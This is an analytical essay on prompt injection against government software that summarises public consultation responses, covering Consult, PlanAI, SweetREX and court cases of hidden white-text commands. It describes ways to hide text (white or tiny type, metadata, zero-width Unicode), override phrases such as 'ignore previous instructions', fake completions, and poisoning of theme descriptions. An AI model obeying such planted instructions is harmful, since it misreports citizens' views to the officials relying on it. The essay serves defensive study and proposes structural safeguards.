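# Prompt injection against government agents that summarise and rank citizen submissions, and structural defences that do not depend on wording

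## How governments use language models to read submissions, and what prompt injection is

Governments ask the public for written views on many subjects. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a UK government team that builds software for other departments, estimates in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that the government runs around 600 public consultations a year and that some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials have usually sorted the responses by hand or paid a contractor to do it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can make a first pass in hours. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and elsewhere now use them to summarise, label and group submissions, and sometimes to pick out those that most deserve an official's time.

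A reading agent is software built on a language model that takes in submissions and produces summaries, labels, scores or routing decisions. It may also use tools such as document search. A submission is anything a member of the public sends to a public body, such as a consultation response, a comment on a proposed rule, an application or a letter. Anyone can write one, which is the point of consulting people, but it also means that most of the agent's input comes from strangers with a stake in the result.

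Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the instructions of someone other than its operator. It is indirect when the text arrives inside material that the operator asked the model to process. A resident could attempt this by submitting a comment about parking with a buried instruction to describe local opinion as favourable. The resident does not need a password or have to break into any system, because the council invited the comment and its software passes it to the model.

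### What goes in and what comes out

Consultation analysis summarises many answers to the same questions, usually as a list of themes with counts or as prose. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) describes how the Canadian government received 64,600 responses to the 26 questions of its consultation on AI strategy and used four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find common themes. The government published its expert committee's 32 papers alongside its summary of them, but did not do the same with the public's answers, so outsiders cannot check its summary of those answers against the originals.

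In England, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning and the University of Liverpool built a similar tool, PlanAI, to summarise responses to local plans, the documents that settle what a council will allow people to build and where. The housing ministry (MHCLG) paid for the pilot and describes how the tool works in *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). PlanAI tags the parts of each submission that concern a given policy area, then reviews all the submissions together and writes summaries by chapter, policy or site. In a first trial, it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

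Five more authorities then tried it. One of them, Greenwich, had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), officers still had to check the drafts, and some early reports did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had. Greater Cambridge also let respondents opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did, and officers read those responses themselves. The Department for Transport has a comparable Consultation Analysis Tool, which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute.

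A US federal agency that proposes a rule must take comments from the public and respond adequately to the significant ones, and a court may strike the rule down if it doesn't. A language model can be used to reduce the comments on a proposal to a set of distinct arguments for the agency to answer. Agencies report that they are developing tools for this, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). Ascher doubts that staff could confirm such a summary without repeating the reading that the tool was meant to save them. If the summary leaves out an argument, the agency may fail to answer it and lose the rule in court, which gives opponents of the rule a reason to cause the omission.

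Casework assistants take one letter or application at a time, so the prompt contains no other citizen's submission for an injection to distort. The Department for Education planned a tool that searches its documents for material relevant to an email from the public and drafts a reply, which a member of staff must review before sending. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* reports that the department expected the tool to handle up to 80% of its monthly queries and to cut the time to draft a reply from 30 minutes to one. Because the model reads internal documents and its output goes back to the sender, an injection in a casework letter could target what the reply promises or reveals, as well as how officials see the case.

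### Consult, step by step

The government has published both a description of i.AI's Consult and its code, so outsiders can follow the tool unusually closely. The description, titled *Consult*, is a May 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), i.AI's parent department at the time. It describes six tasks that run one after another. In each task, the software loads a template containing instructions, inserts the material for that task, sends the result to the model, and checks that the answer has the right structure. If the material is too long for one prompt, the software splits it into batches.

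1. **Question expansion.** The model turns the short consultation question into a longer one that makes sense on its own, using context from a summary of the consultation's aims.
2. **Sentiment analysis.** The model reads each free-text response and labels it as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposed change.
3. **Topic generation.** The software puts responses into batches according to those labels, and the model lists the topics that occur in each batch.
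4. **Topic condensation.** The model merges the lists from the different batches and removes duplicates, which leaves a much shorter master list.
5. **Topic refinement.** The model rewords the topics, in particular so that their names no longer express agreement or disagreement.
6. **Topic mapping.** The model returns to the responses, assigns to each one the topics from the final list that it touches on, and gives a reason.

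The last task is theme mapping, which means identifying which themes from a fixed list each response mentions. According to the *Consult Evaluation*, the policy team reviews the generated themes before the mapping begins and may add, edit or remove any of them. The evaluation also found that Consult's mappings agreed closely with those of human reviewers. After the mapping, a dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them open the original responses.

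The public's own words enter this pipeline at tasks 2, 3 and 6. DSIT notes that the team formats the data but does not change the free text. Tasks 4 and 5 work on topic lists that a model wrote after reading the public's words, so anything a submission managed to plant in a topic name would carry over into them. Task 3 is the most exposed because many people's responses share one prompt, so the model reads a line in one response alongside all the others when it decides what the batch is about. The structure check catches an answer with a missing field, but not a wrong topic in a well-formed list.

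i.AI has since changed the design. The analysis runs on an open-source package called ThemeFinder, and in the version that the package's *API reference* documents, the main function has no sentiment step. It goes from generation through condensation and refinement to mapping, and ends with a new task, detail detection, in which the model reads responses 20 at a time and flags those that offer specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. The flags amount to a shortlist of responses worth a closer look, so this consultation tool now does a little ranking as well.

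According to *Innovation and prototyping*, the part of the government's digital roadmap with the newest figures on Consult's use, the pilot has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and i.AI plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. A July 2026 notice, *Consult* (2026), directs interested teams to a waitlist, and i.AI states on its own *Consult* page that it cannot currently take on new consultations.

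The current model is harder to identify. In 2025 DSIT named GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. None of the three newer pages names a model. ThemeFinder works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, according to i.AI's *ThemeFinder* download page, so the team could have replaced GPT-4o without changing the rest of the pipeline.

The risks section of DSIT's record covers biases that a commercial model may bring from its training data, the difficulty of explaining how such a model reached its answer, specialist terms and acronyms that the model may misread, and legal concerns about whether officials will still properly consider every response. It does not mention respondents who write text to mislead the model. Elsewhere in the record, DSIT describes standard security measures, such as vetted staff, data centres in London and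 a firewall that admits only government addresses. These measures do not block text written to mislead the model, because officials upload the consultation responses themselves. The omission does not prove that the team never considered the risk, because the record predates deployment and a public form may leave out things that engineers have discussed. But a department deciding whether to use Consult would have found no warning about it in the record.

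### Comments on US rules: SweetREX

The most detailed public information about comment sorting in a US agency concerns SweetREX, a tool that may never have been used. It is named after Christopher Sweet, an associate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. DOGE pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025, and the advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and user guides through freedom-of-information requests.

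*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the reviewer guide that opens the released file, describes software that goes through the department's regulations section by section and recommends what to delete. Deletion is the default, and staff who disagree have to write down why. The software then drafts the proposed rule. When the comment period closes, the legal team requests a comment analysis for a range of dates, and the software sorts the comments into "argument groupings" and summarises each one. Lawyers review the groupings, combine similar ones, and select the arguments that belong in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft of that rule a few minutes later.

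So the lawyers choose among arguments that the software has already grouped, named and summarised. If an argument is missing from every grouping, they cannot choose it unless they go back to the comments themselves. An attacker would therefore want to influence the grouping, either to get a fringe argument its own group or to have a strong objection merged into a weak one. Since the lawyers' selections also feed the draft of the final rule, phrasing planted by a commenter might reach the published text, and a lawyer's edit would be the last chance to remove it.

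How effective that obstacle is depends partly on how fast the process runs. According to one slide, analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments takes 0.2 hours per section of regulation with the tool, compared with 10 hours for lawyers alone. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives 2.4 hours compared with 36, also from the presentation. Neither pair of figures deserves much trust, since a former Labor Department employee told the outlet that such reviews often took weeks. But a lawyer with only 12 minutes, or even 2.4 hours, for 100,000 comments would not be able to read many of them.

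HUD did not tell FedScoop whether it had deployed SweetREX, and its inventory of AI uses does not include the tool. In *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, a commentary for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry also calls the tool's use unclear. SweetREX is therefore good evidence of how officials have imagined this kind of system, but it does not show what happens when one runs.

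### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains both the operator's instructions and the citizen's letter. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers can mark the operator's instructions and train the model to prioritise them, and this does shift its behaviour. But the marks are also tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a tendency learned in training. No separate mechanism stops a sentence in the letter from affecting the output as a command would.

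A developer also cannot block the letter's influence, because a useful summary has to depend on the letter. The letter should affect the output as content and never as an instruction. That difference depends on what the sentences mean and what the model does with them, so no rule about their position in the prompt can separate content from instructions.

In December 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article disputes the comparison between the two attacks, which he had often heard from other security professionals.

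Programs use SQL to query databases, and SQL injection is an attack nearly 30 years old. Suppose a library's website pastes whatever a visitor types into the surname box straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it and perhaps return every borrower's record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine treats whatever is in the slot as a value. This works because the engine has always handled commands and values differently.

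In prompt injection, as in SQL injection, data ends up acting as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping instructions and data separate, but he argues that this fix doesn't carry over to language models, which make no internal distinction between the two and only ever predict the "next token". Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the operator's instructions, and marks that show the model which part is data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

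He prefers another old idea from security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Some risk remains after every precaution, and the organisation has to manage it. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model.

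David C bases this argument on how the models work and offers no measurements. He hedges it with "very possible" and "a good chance", and it allows for models that resist far more attacks than their predecessors did, though even these would offer no guarantee. An attacker can get past a filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" by rephrasing, and there are endless ways to rephrase. Defences like this filter are wording-dependent, meaning they work only if a filter or the model itself recognises the attack in the text. David C puts more weight on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. These are structural defences, which the system's design enforces, so their guarantee holds whatever the submission says.

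His main design advice concerns tools. He quotes a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads emails from strangers, for example, should have access only to what a stranger may access. The rule suits casework assistants well but consultation summaries less so, because Consult, as DSIT describes it, has no tools to take away. It still has a privilege that no respondent has, which is to write the summary that officials read in place of a thousand other people's submissions.

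In October 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the government how it had assessed the risk of prompt injection when generative AI processes material from outside government, and whether it had detected any such attacks. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that the government had assessed the risk, including from outside material, as part of its Generative AI Framework of January 2024 and kept it under continual review. He did not say whether it had detected any attacks, according to the text of the reply on Willison's blog. The reply came from DSIT, which published Consult's record seven months later. The record's list of risks does not include prompt injection, even though the framework names it.

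### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, used to judge defences. The attacker here is a member of the public, who may be a resident, a company or a campaign group, and who can only write a submission. The attacker controls every character of that submission and of any attached file the public body accepts, but cannot change the operator's instructions, the code, the model or anyone else's submission, and has no help from inside the public body.

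Governments cannot safely assume that attackers don't know how the system works. i.AI publishes ThemeFinder's prompts and code, so a respondent can install the package and test a submission alongside invented responses, though perhaps not on the same model that the government uses. This makes it easy to prepare an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Greater Cambridge has gone further in the interest of transparency. According to MHCLG, its website summarises a comment while the respondent is submitting it and lets the respondent amend the summary. This helps protect honest residents from being misread, but it would also show an attacker how a model handles different wordings.

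The attacker wants their opinion to have more influence than it would if they had submitted it honestly. They might try to make the summary misreport what other people wrote, or to get a better label, score or place in the queue for their own submission. Persuasive writing does not count as prompt injection, and neither does exaggeration that would mislead a human reader just as much.

Flooding is a separate problem from injection. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin worries that AI will let people swamp public participation, and mentions a tool that already writes objections to UK planning applications. He proposes limiting each citizen to one contribution, but that would not stop injection, where a single submission may be enough. The threat model also leaves out bias on the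 operator's side, such as SweetREX's presumption in favour of deletion, because no submission causes it.

### An invented example: the high street

Suppose a council asks residents whether it should close the high street to cars. It receives 1,000 responses, 620 against the closure and 380 for it. A language model reads them in 20 batches of 50 and writes a summary for the councillors, who will not read the responses themselves. The council also wants to hear from some respondents in person, so the system ranks the responses and shortlists 25 people for a hearing.

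If responses are assigned to batches at random, a typical batch has 31 against the closure and 19 in favour. Each response is one of 50 in its batch and one of 1,000 overall, and if counted correctly it can change the result by one vote. The shortlist has 25 places, one for every 40 respondents. If it matched the overall split, 15 or 16 of those places would go to opponents of the closure.

One of the 380 supporters wants the councillors to read that most residents favour the closure, and also wants a seat at the hearing. This resident can submit one response and write anything in it.

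## Hidden text in submitted documents

The resident who wants the high street closed to cars could start by sending a PDF. A councillor who opened it would see two polite paragraphs in favour of the closure. A third paragraph between them, in white type on the white page, would contain an instruction for any AI system to report that most residents agree. The council's software would extract the text from the file and put all three paragraphs into the prompt.

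This works because an ordinary PDF stores its text as drawing instructions, each of which places characters at a particular spot in a particular font, size and colour. A PDF viewer follows these instructions to produce the rendered page that a person sees. Extraction software collects the characters, known as the file's text layer, and usually drops their colour and size. The format does not require the text layer and the rendered page to match.

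### Ways to hide text

The simplest way to hide text is to make it white. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's guide for Brazilian lawyers, lists several other methods: type at size one or zero, text beyond the edge of the page, text underneath an image, and text in the metadata, the fields that hold details such as a file's author and title. Sagin suggests copying everything in a PDF into a plain text editor, where white or tiny text appears in ordinary black. This would not reveal text in the metadata, because metadata is not part of the page.

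Invisible text also has legitimate uses. When an office scans a letter, its software often lays invisible characters over the image so that people can search it. These characters are stored separately from the image, so a sender could replace them with anything without changing the image. A public body that deleted all invisible text would remove the attack, but also the only machine-readable version of many legitimate letters.

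Some characters are invisible whatever their colour. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width spaces and other characters that most programs do not display. One set corresponds to the characters on an ordinary keyboard, so a sender can write whole sentences in it, and some language models can decode them. These characters can survive pasting into a web form, so a consultation that accepts only typed answers still has to deal with them.

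### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a bariatric surgery company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule that the other side has failed to respond as required. The motion also contained instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model reviewing it to make its output agree with the motion. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* gives the type size as three points, while an article on Mondaq by the law firm Jones Walker gives four. According to the judge, quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), the instructions also directed the model to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error to correct in Elliott's favour.

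Someone at the court found the hidden text without software, by looking closely at two of Elliott's filings that had more white space than his others. Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott then hid more, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing in which he said he hoped the reader couldn't see it. He also hid a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

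Elliott told Judge Spader that he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the court's orders consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading what he filed. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader did not find this credible. On 6 August he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required paper filings, but let the lawsuit continue.

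Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Judge Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He sanctioned the attempt itself, comparing it to a private word with the judge that the other side cannot hear or answer. The state's new AI rule, made that June, requires people to verify an AI tool's output but does not cover tampering with its input, so he relied instead on a court's general power to protect its own proceedings.

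404 Media's reporters then uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, which went against Elliott. When they asked about an injection, its reply was that it had noticed one and ignored it. The test was one run of one model, and the outlet reports no comparison with a copy of the motion without the injection. A weak motion might lose either way, and a model's account of why it reached an answer is poor evidence of what influenced it.

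### The Parauapebas labour court

Spader found no American ruling to follow, so he cited one from Brazil, which he translated with Google's Gemini. The court in that case did use AI. A machine operator on a farm near Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, had sued his employer for overtime and other payments. His lawyers' opening petition included a line in white capitals instructing AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever command it received.

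On 12 May 2026 Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Júnior fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (some US$16,000). The law allowed a fine of up to 20%. According to Sagin, the judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the hidden command, whether or not it had any effect. The state bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days that week, according to TARDE's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*.

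Brazil's labour courts use a system called Galileu to help judges and staff analyse filings and draft decisions. The regional court that developed Galileu said that the system detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and kept the passage from being processed, and that the judge examined the passage himself before acting. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces the court's statement in English. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*, which cites the ruling, also says that Galileu raised the alert and blocked the text. Sagin credits the judge with the discovery and says that he revealed the text by changing its colour. The two accounts can both be true if the alert came first.

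The court's statement does not explain how Galileu detected the passage. A check for white type would work regardless of the wording, but a check for sentences addressed to an AI would depend on it.

The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge. They said they had wanted to protect their client from the AI and that they expected a higher court to reverse the decision, according to VEJA's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*. One of them said she was a former partner of the other and had no access to the case file before the ruling. The judge considered the intent unmistakable and thought the target could have been the court's AI or the employer's.

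The wording fits the employer's AI better, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But the employer never filed a defence, so no AI could have written a weak one, and the judge accepted that the hidden line had done no concrete harm. Neither court saw a model obey or resist a hidden instruction. In Connecticut no model read the text, and in Parauapebas, according to the developer, software withheld it from the model.

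### How common it is, and whether it works

On 20 May, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, ordered a police inquiry after its technicians found hidden commands in petitions. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) quotes the court's president, Herman Benjamin, as saying that its AI tool was built with "specific commands" that stop such tricks. If those commands are instructions to the model, this defence too depends on wording. The court also claims that its safeguards neutralised every attempt, but the newspaper cites no independent test.

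By November the STJ had scanned almost 6 million filings. The scan flagged 116, and reviewers confirmed hidden commands in at least 40 of them, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about one filing in 150,000, though the scan counts only the types of hidden text it can detect.

Cases have also reached the Supreme Court. In September, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reported that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer who admitted using the technique and blamed "anguish". One of them, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to write his votes. On 1 October, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported a fine of R$5,000 for a lawyer whose client was accused over the January 2023 riots in Brasília. Courts have also started to write procedures. The Acre state court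 adopted a security protocol against prompt injection in July, according to its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, 2026).

Job applicants may hide injections in their documents far more often. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, a trade press article in Search Engine Journal, mentions a May 2026 study of 196,682 CVs that found hidden injections in roughly 1%, or nearly 2,000. The article's one-line summary doesn't separate imperative injections from content substitution, such as an invented qualification in white type, and the two call for different defences. The figure is therefore only a rough sign that people try this when they expect software to read their documents first.

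Counting methods alone can't explain the gap between 1% and one in 150,000. A lawyer signs a filing, an opponent reads it, and a judge can fine the lawyer for what is in it. A job applicant who hides text in a CV risks little more than rejection. Someone responding to a consultation also risks little, although most respondents have less to gain than a job applicant.

None of these cases involves a consultation or a rulemaking docket, so they cannot be used to estimate how often hidden text appears in either. A department would have to scan its own files to find out. It could do this with little effort for past consultations as well as new ones, because the hidden text stays in the original file for as long as the department keeps it.

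The clearest evidence that hidden text can work is a December 2025 demonstration by researchers at the security firm PromptArmor, described in a Jones Walker article on Mondaq. They hid text disguised as a witness quotation in a document and gave it to Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for lawyers. When a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, its output included the attacker's web address, and a fake login page appeared over the chat. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. A plain summariser would not have produced the login page, which depended on what Vincent could display, but the hidden text did reach the model and change its output.

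### Giving the model only what a person can see

A public body can remove the hidden channel, without having to recognise attacks, by giving the model only text that a person looking at the submission would also see. There are two main ways to build this structural defence.

The first is to accept only plain text, typed into a form, with no attachments. Plain text has no colour, type size or page position that could be used to hide words. The software still has to remove invisible characters, most simply by allowing only characters on an approved list. The list needs some care because Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters to control how letters join.

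Sagin notes that in 2025 the state court of Rondônia recommended converting files to plain text as one of several precautions. But if the software converts a PDF by extracting its text layer, it keeps the white sentence and loses the colour that would have given it away. An official who reads the converted text will see the sentence, but in a large consultation perhaps no official will read it.

The second way suits letters, reports and anything else that arrives as a file. The software renders each page as an image, discards the original text layer, and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters back into characters. White type on a white page doesn't show in the image, so OCR can't read it. The image also leaves out metadata and any text under a picture or off the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes this method in CoCounsel,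 its legal assistant, which applies OCR to every Word and PDF file that a user imports. The company offers no test results. Sagin believes that few systems work like this, since most take the text layer whenever a file has one, so a department buying a reading agent would need to ask which method it uses.

The guarantee weakens where text is faint but still visible. Elliott pointed out to 404 Media that filing on paper would not stop someone from printing a line in light grey, which the clerk's scanner might pick up. OCR software often sharpens contrast before recognising text, so it may recover type that a person would miss. Officials can deal with this by reading the same recognised text that the model receives, where a faint line would be as legible as any other, and keeping the original beside it for reference.

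The software can also compare the recognised text with the discarded text layer and flag any file where the two differ a lot. This catches concealment however the attacker phrases the instruction, and it alerts officials to the attempt. It will also raise false alarms, for example on old scans whose invisible text came from poor character recognition, so a person should check a flagged file before anyone accuses the sender.

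Rendering submissions as images and reading them with OCR introduces mistakes, especially with handwriting, faint photocopies, tables and pages in columns. If OCR drops the word "not", an objection becomes support. OCR will read a typed PDF from a company's lawyers almost perfectly but may misread a handwritten letter, so a body that uses it should check samples of each kind and let officials correct the text. Paper letters need OCR anyway, so the new errors come from typed files, whose text layer would usually have been exact.

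"What a person can see" is also a difficult standard because not everyone reads by sight. A well-made PDF contains headings and image descriptions that a blind person's screen reader reads aloud. Rendering removes these along with the attacker's hidden text. If a respondent has described a chart for blind readers, the model will not receive the description, and neither will a blind official who has only the page image. The body should therefore keep the original file for people and use the rendered version only for the model. A form that accepts only typed text excludes people who cannot use it, unless they can also reply by letter or telephone.

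Either method keeps the resident's white paragraph from reaching the council's model, but the resident can still change the text to black. That would be reckless in court, where an opponent and a judge would read it. The councillors will not read the 1,000 responses, so a visible instruction on the second page of one of them may go as unnoticed as a hidden one.

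## How one submission can steer a summary

The resident now uses black text instead of white for the instruction to report that most residents agree. How much damage the instruction can do depends on which other submissions are in the same prompt and on what the software does with the model's answer.

### All the responses in one prompt

Suppose the council's software puts all 1,000 responses into a single prompt, after an instruction to summarise what residents think. The model doesn't count the responses on each side. An honest response is one of 1,000 influences on the sentence about what most residents want, but one containing an injected instruction could determine that sentence on its own.

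The resident could write an override, which is an instruction to drop the task or disregard the other responses. A fake completion imitates the end of the responses and the start of the summary, so that the model continues from an opening the resident wrote. In content substitution, the resident could give no instruction and instead invent a survey showing wide support, which the model might report as established fact. A filter that looks for commands would miss this.

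If the attack works, the councillors read that most residents support the closure, although 620 of the 1,000 oppose it. The rest of the summary can be accurate. It might describe the shopkeepers' objections well but present them as a minority view.

### Responses in batches

With 20 batches of 50, the injected response shares a prompt with only 49 others. Suppose the model labels each response as for or against the closure. A typical batch has 31 opponents, and if the injection made the model label all of them as supporters, the council's totals would go from 620 against and 380 for to 589 and 411. One resident would have changed how 31 other people were counted, but opponents would still have a clear majority.

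The resident may also be able to influence which 49 other responses are in the batch. The 2025 version of Consult, for example, batched responses by sentiment. A resident who supported the closure could open with a complaint about it so that the model labelled the response as opposition. The software would then batch the injection with the objections the resident wanted to weaken.

An injection's effect is harder to contain when the model lists themes than when it assigns labels. For each batch of submissions, the model returns a list of themes with descriptions, and an injection could make it leave one out. This matters little if the theme is common, since other batches will include it. But if only two residents mention ambulance access and both are in this batch, the summary will omit their point.

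The injection could also make the model write a theme description that includes an instruction about how to merge the lists. The software would then insert this description into the condensation prompt alongside the themes from the other 19 batches, so the resident's instruction would reach that prompt even though the response itself does not. If the model follows the instruction, separate objections about trade, deliveries and disabled parking might become one theme called "general concerns", even though most of them came from batches that the response never entered. The mapping step would then assign that theme to hundreds of responses, and councillors could learn almost nothing from the count even if it were exactly right.

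A filter on incoming submissions would not catch the instruction at this stage, because a model wrote the text that contains it. But the attack needs one model call to copy the instruction into a description and another to obey it, and any rewording in between may remove it. *CPInj*, a machine-learning conference paper, describes a similar route in systems where several parties improve a prompt separately and a server merges their versions. A malicious instruction in one party's text can spread through the merge, although this is harder than ordinary prompt injection. A consultation pipeline is a different system and may be easier or harder to attack.

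Officials who review the themes before mapping would probably notice an instruction in a description, but they would be less likely to notice that three objections had been merged into one, especially if the refinement step had already tidied the wording. The main function in *ThemeFinder* also outputs intermediate results, so a team could compare the lists from each batch with the final list. The package's download page describes it as an incubation project and advises against using it for critical work yet.

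### The consensus-statement experiment

*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested the one-prompt design on real political opinions from a 2023 experiment by Tessler and colleagues. In that experiment, groups of about five people in the UK discussed issues such as the minimum wage, and a language model drafted statements of their common view. The data cover 1,034 participants and 462 prompts, and each prompt contains a policy question and three to six opinions.

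The researchers drew a test sample linked to 92 questions. A model wrote a consensus statement from the genuine opinions, and wrote another after the researchers overwrote one participant's opinion with an injection. A small classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. An attack succeeded if the label changed. The researchers trained the classifier on labels from GPT-4o, and it was about 98% accurate on opinions it had not seen, but they don't report a similar check on consensus statements.

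Each injection replaced an opinion that was already on the attacker's side, so the balance of views in the group stayed the same and an extra vote could not explain a changed verdict. The high-street resident likewise already supports the closure and wants their view to count for more.

The researchers classified attacks along four dimensions. An attack can be readable to people or look more like code, and they tested only readable ones. It can tell the model to ignore its task (an override), or it can supply a fake completion. It can support the proposal or criticise it. It can use one of five rhetorical strategies: emotional appeals, false authority, direct orders, claims that agreement is impossible, and misleading statistics.

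On LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fake completions that criticised the proposal were the most effective attack. They moved 64.2% of agreeing statements and 95.8% of ambiguous ones to disagreement. The overall success rate was lower, at 46.3%, because it also includes statements that already disagreed. Elsewhere, the paper reports 75.1%, 97.2% and 45.5% for the same attack, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern.

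Fake completions also worked in the other direction, moving 76% of disagreeing statements to agreement. Overrides were weaker and less predictable. When overrides criticised the proposal, 76.4% of ambiguous statements moved to agreement instead of disagreement, perhaps because of the model's prior leanings. These cases count as successes because the measure includes any change of verdict. This suits a council, which needs the summary to be right, but it overstates an attacker's control.

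GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was harder to manipulate. Fake completions succeeded 34.0% of the time when they criticised the proposal and 32.2% when they supported it, while overrides succeeded 24.6% and 27.7% of the time, respectively. But the verdict stayed the same for fewer than a third of ambiguous statements under critical attacks, and for fewer than a quarter under supportive ones.

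All these rates leave out cases where the model got the majority wrong before any attack, which happened in 35.4% of LLaMA's statements. The researchers had to exclude these cases to isolate the effect of the injection. A council could not exclude them, because it uses the model to find out what the majority thinks. It would receive some wrong summaries even without an attack, so it could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error.

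Tessler's participants also criticised the draft statements and chose a final one, so they might have rejected a draft that an injection had taken over. Most consultations lack this safeguard. Gudiño and colleagues tested only the stage at which people submit opinions.

The researchers also tested whether an injection works in larger groups, where one opinion is less than a fifth of the input. They used 26,502 comments that candidates in Swiss parliamentary elections had written for Smartvote, a website that helps voters compare them, and combined between 5 and 40 comments from the same party into simulated party statements. Success rates ranged from 19.9% to 26.0%, and a single injection remained effective with more than 30 participants. This is the closest evidence for the council's batches of 50. It suggests that honest responses do not dilute an injection the way they dilute a vote, although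 40 comments are still far fewer than 1,000.

### Why divided groups are easiest to tip

An injection against the majority view has to overcome most of the text in the prompt when four people in a group of five agree. But if two agree, two disagree and one is unsure, the model has no clear majority to report, and a forceful line from one participant may be enough to make the statement favour one side.

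The verdict definitions also help explain why the same attack moved more ambiguous statements than agreeing ones to disagreement. An ambiguous statement needs only a slight lean to count as disagreeing, while an agreeing statement has to reverse its lean. Supportive fake completions were an exception, moving slightly more disagreeing statements (76%) than ambiguous ones (73.6%) to agreement.

Residents oppose the high street closure by 62% to 38%, so getting the model to report that most support it would be a large change. The resident could try for a smaller change and get it to report that residents are divided. An attacker can pursue this kind of result by claiming that agreement is impossible, which was the most successful strategy among supportive attacks on LLaMA, at 47.8% with overrides and 56.4% with fake completions. "Residents are divided" is also a believable summary of the actual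 split, so a councillor would have little reason to question it, and it might be all the resident needs.

People often care most about winning close questions. Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that higher stakes give people an obvious incentive to steer a model that aggregates opinions, including by prompt injection. They also point out that the losing side can check a vote count because everyone can see the rule that produced the result. A model's consensus statement has no such rule to inspect, and running the model again may give a different statement. The losing side would have grounds to doubt the result even if nobody had tampered with it.

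### Training the model to resist

Gudiño and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness through direct preference optimisation, a training method. They paired the statement the model wrote from the genuine opinions with the one it wrote under attack, and kept the pairs whose verdicts differed. For each injected prompt, the training makes the genuine statement more likely relative to the one written under attack. It also compares these probabilities with the original model's, which discourages the new version from drifting too far.

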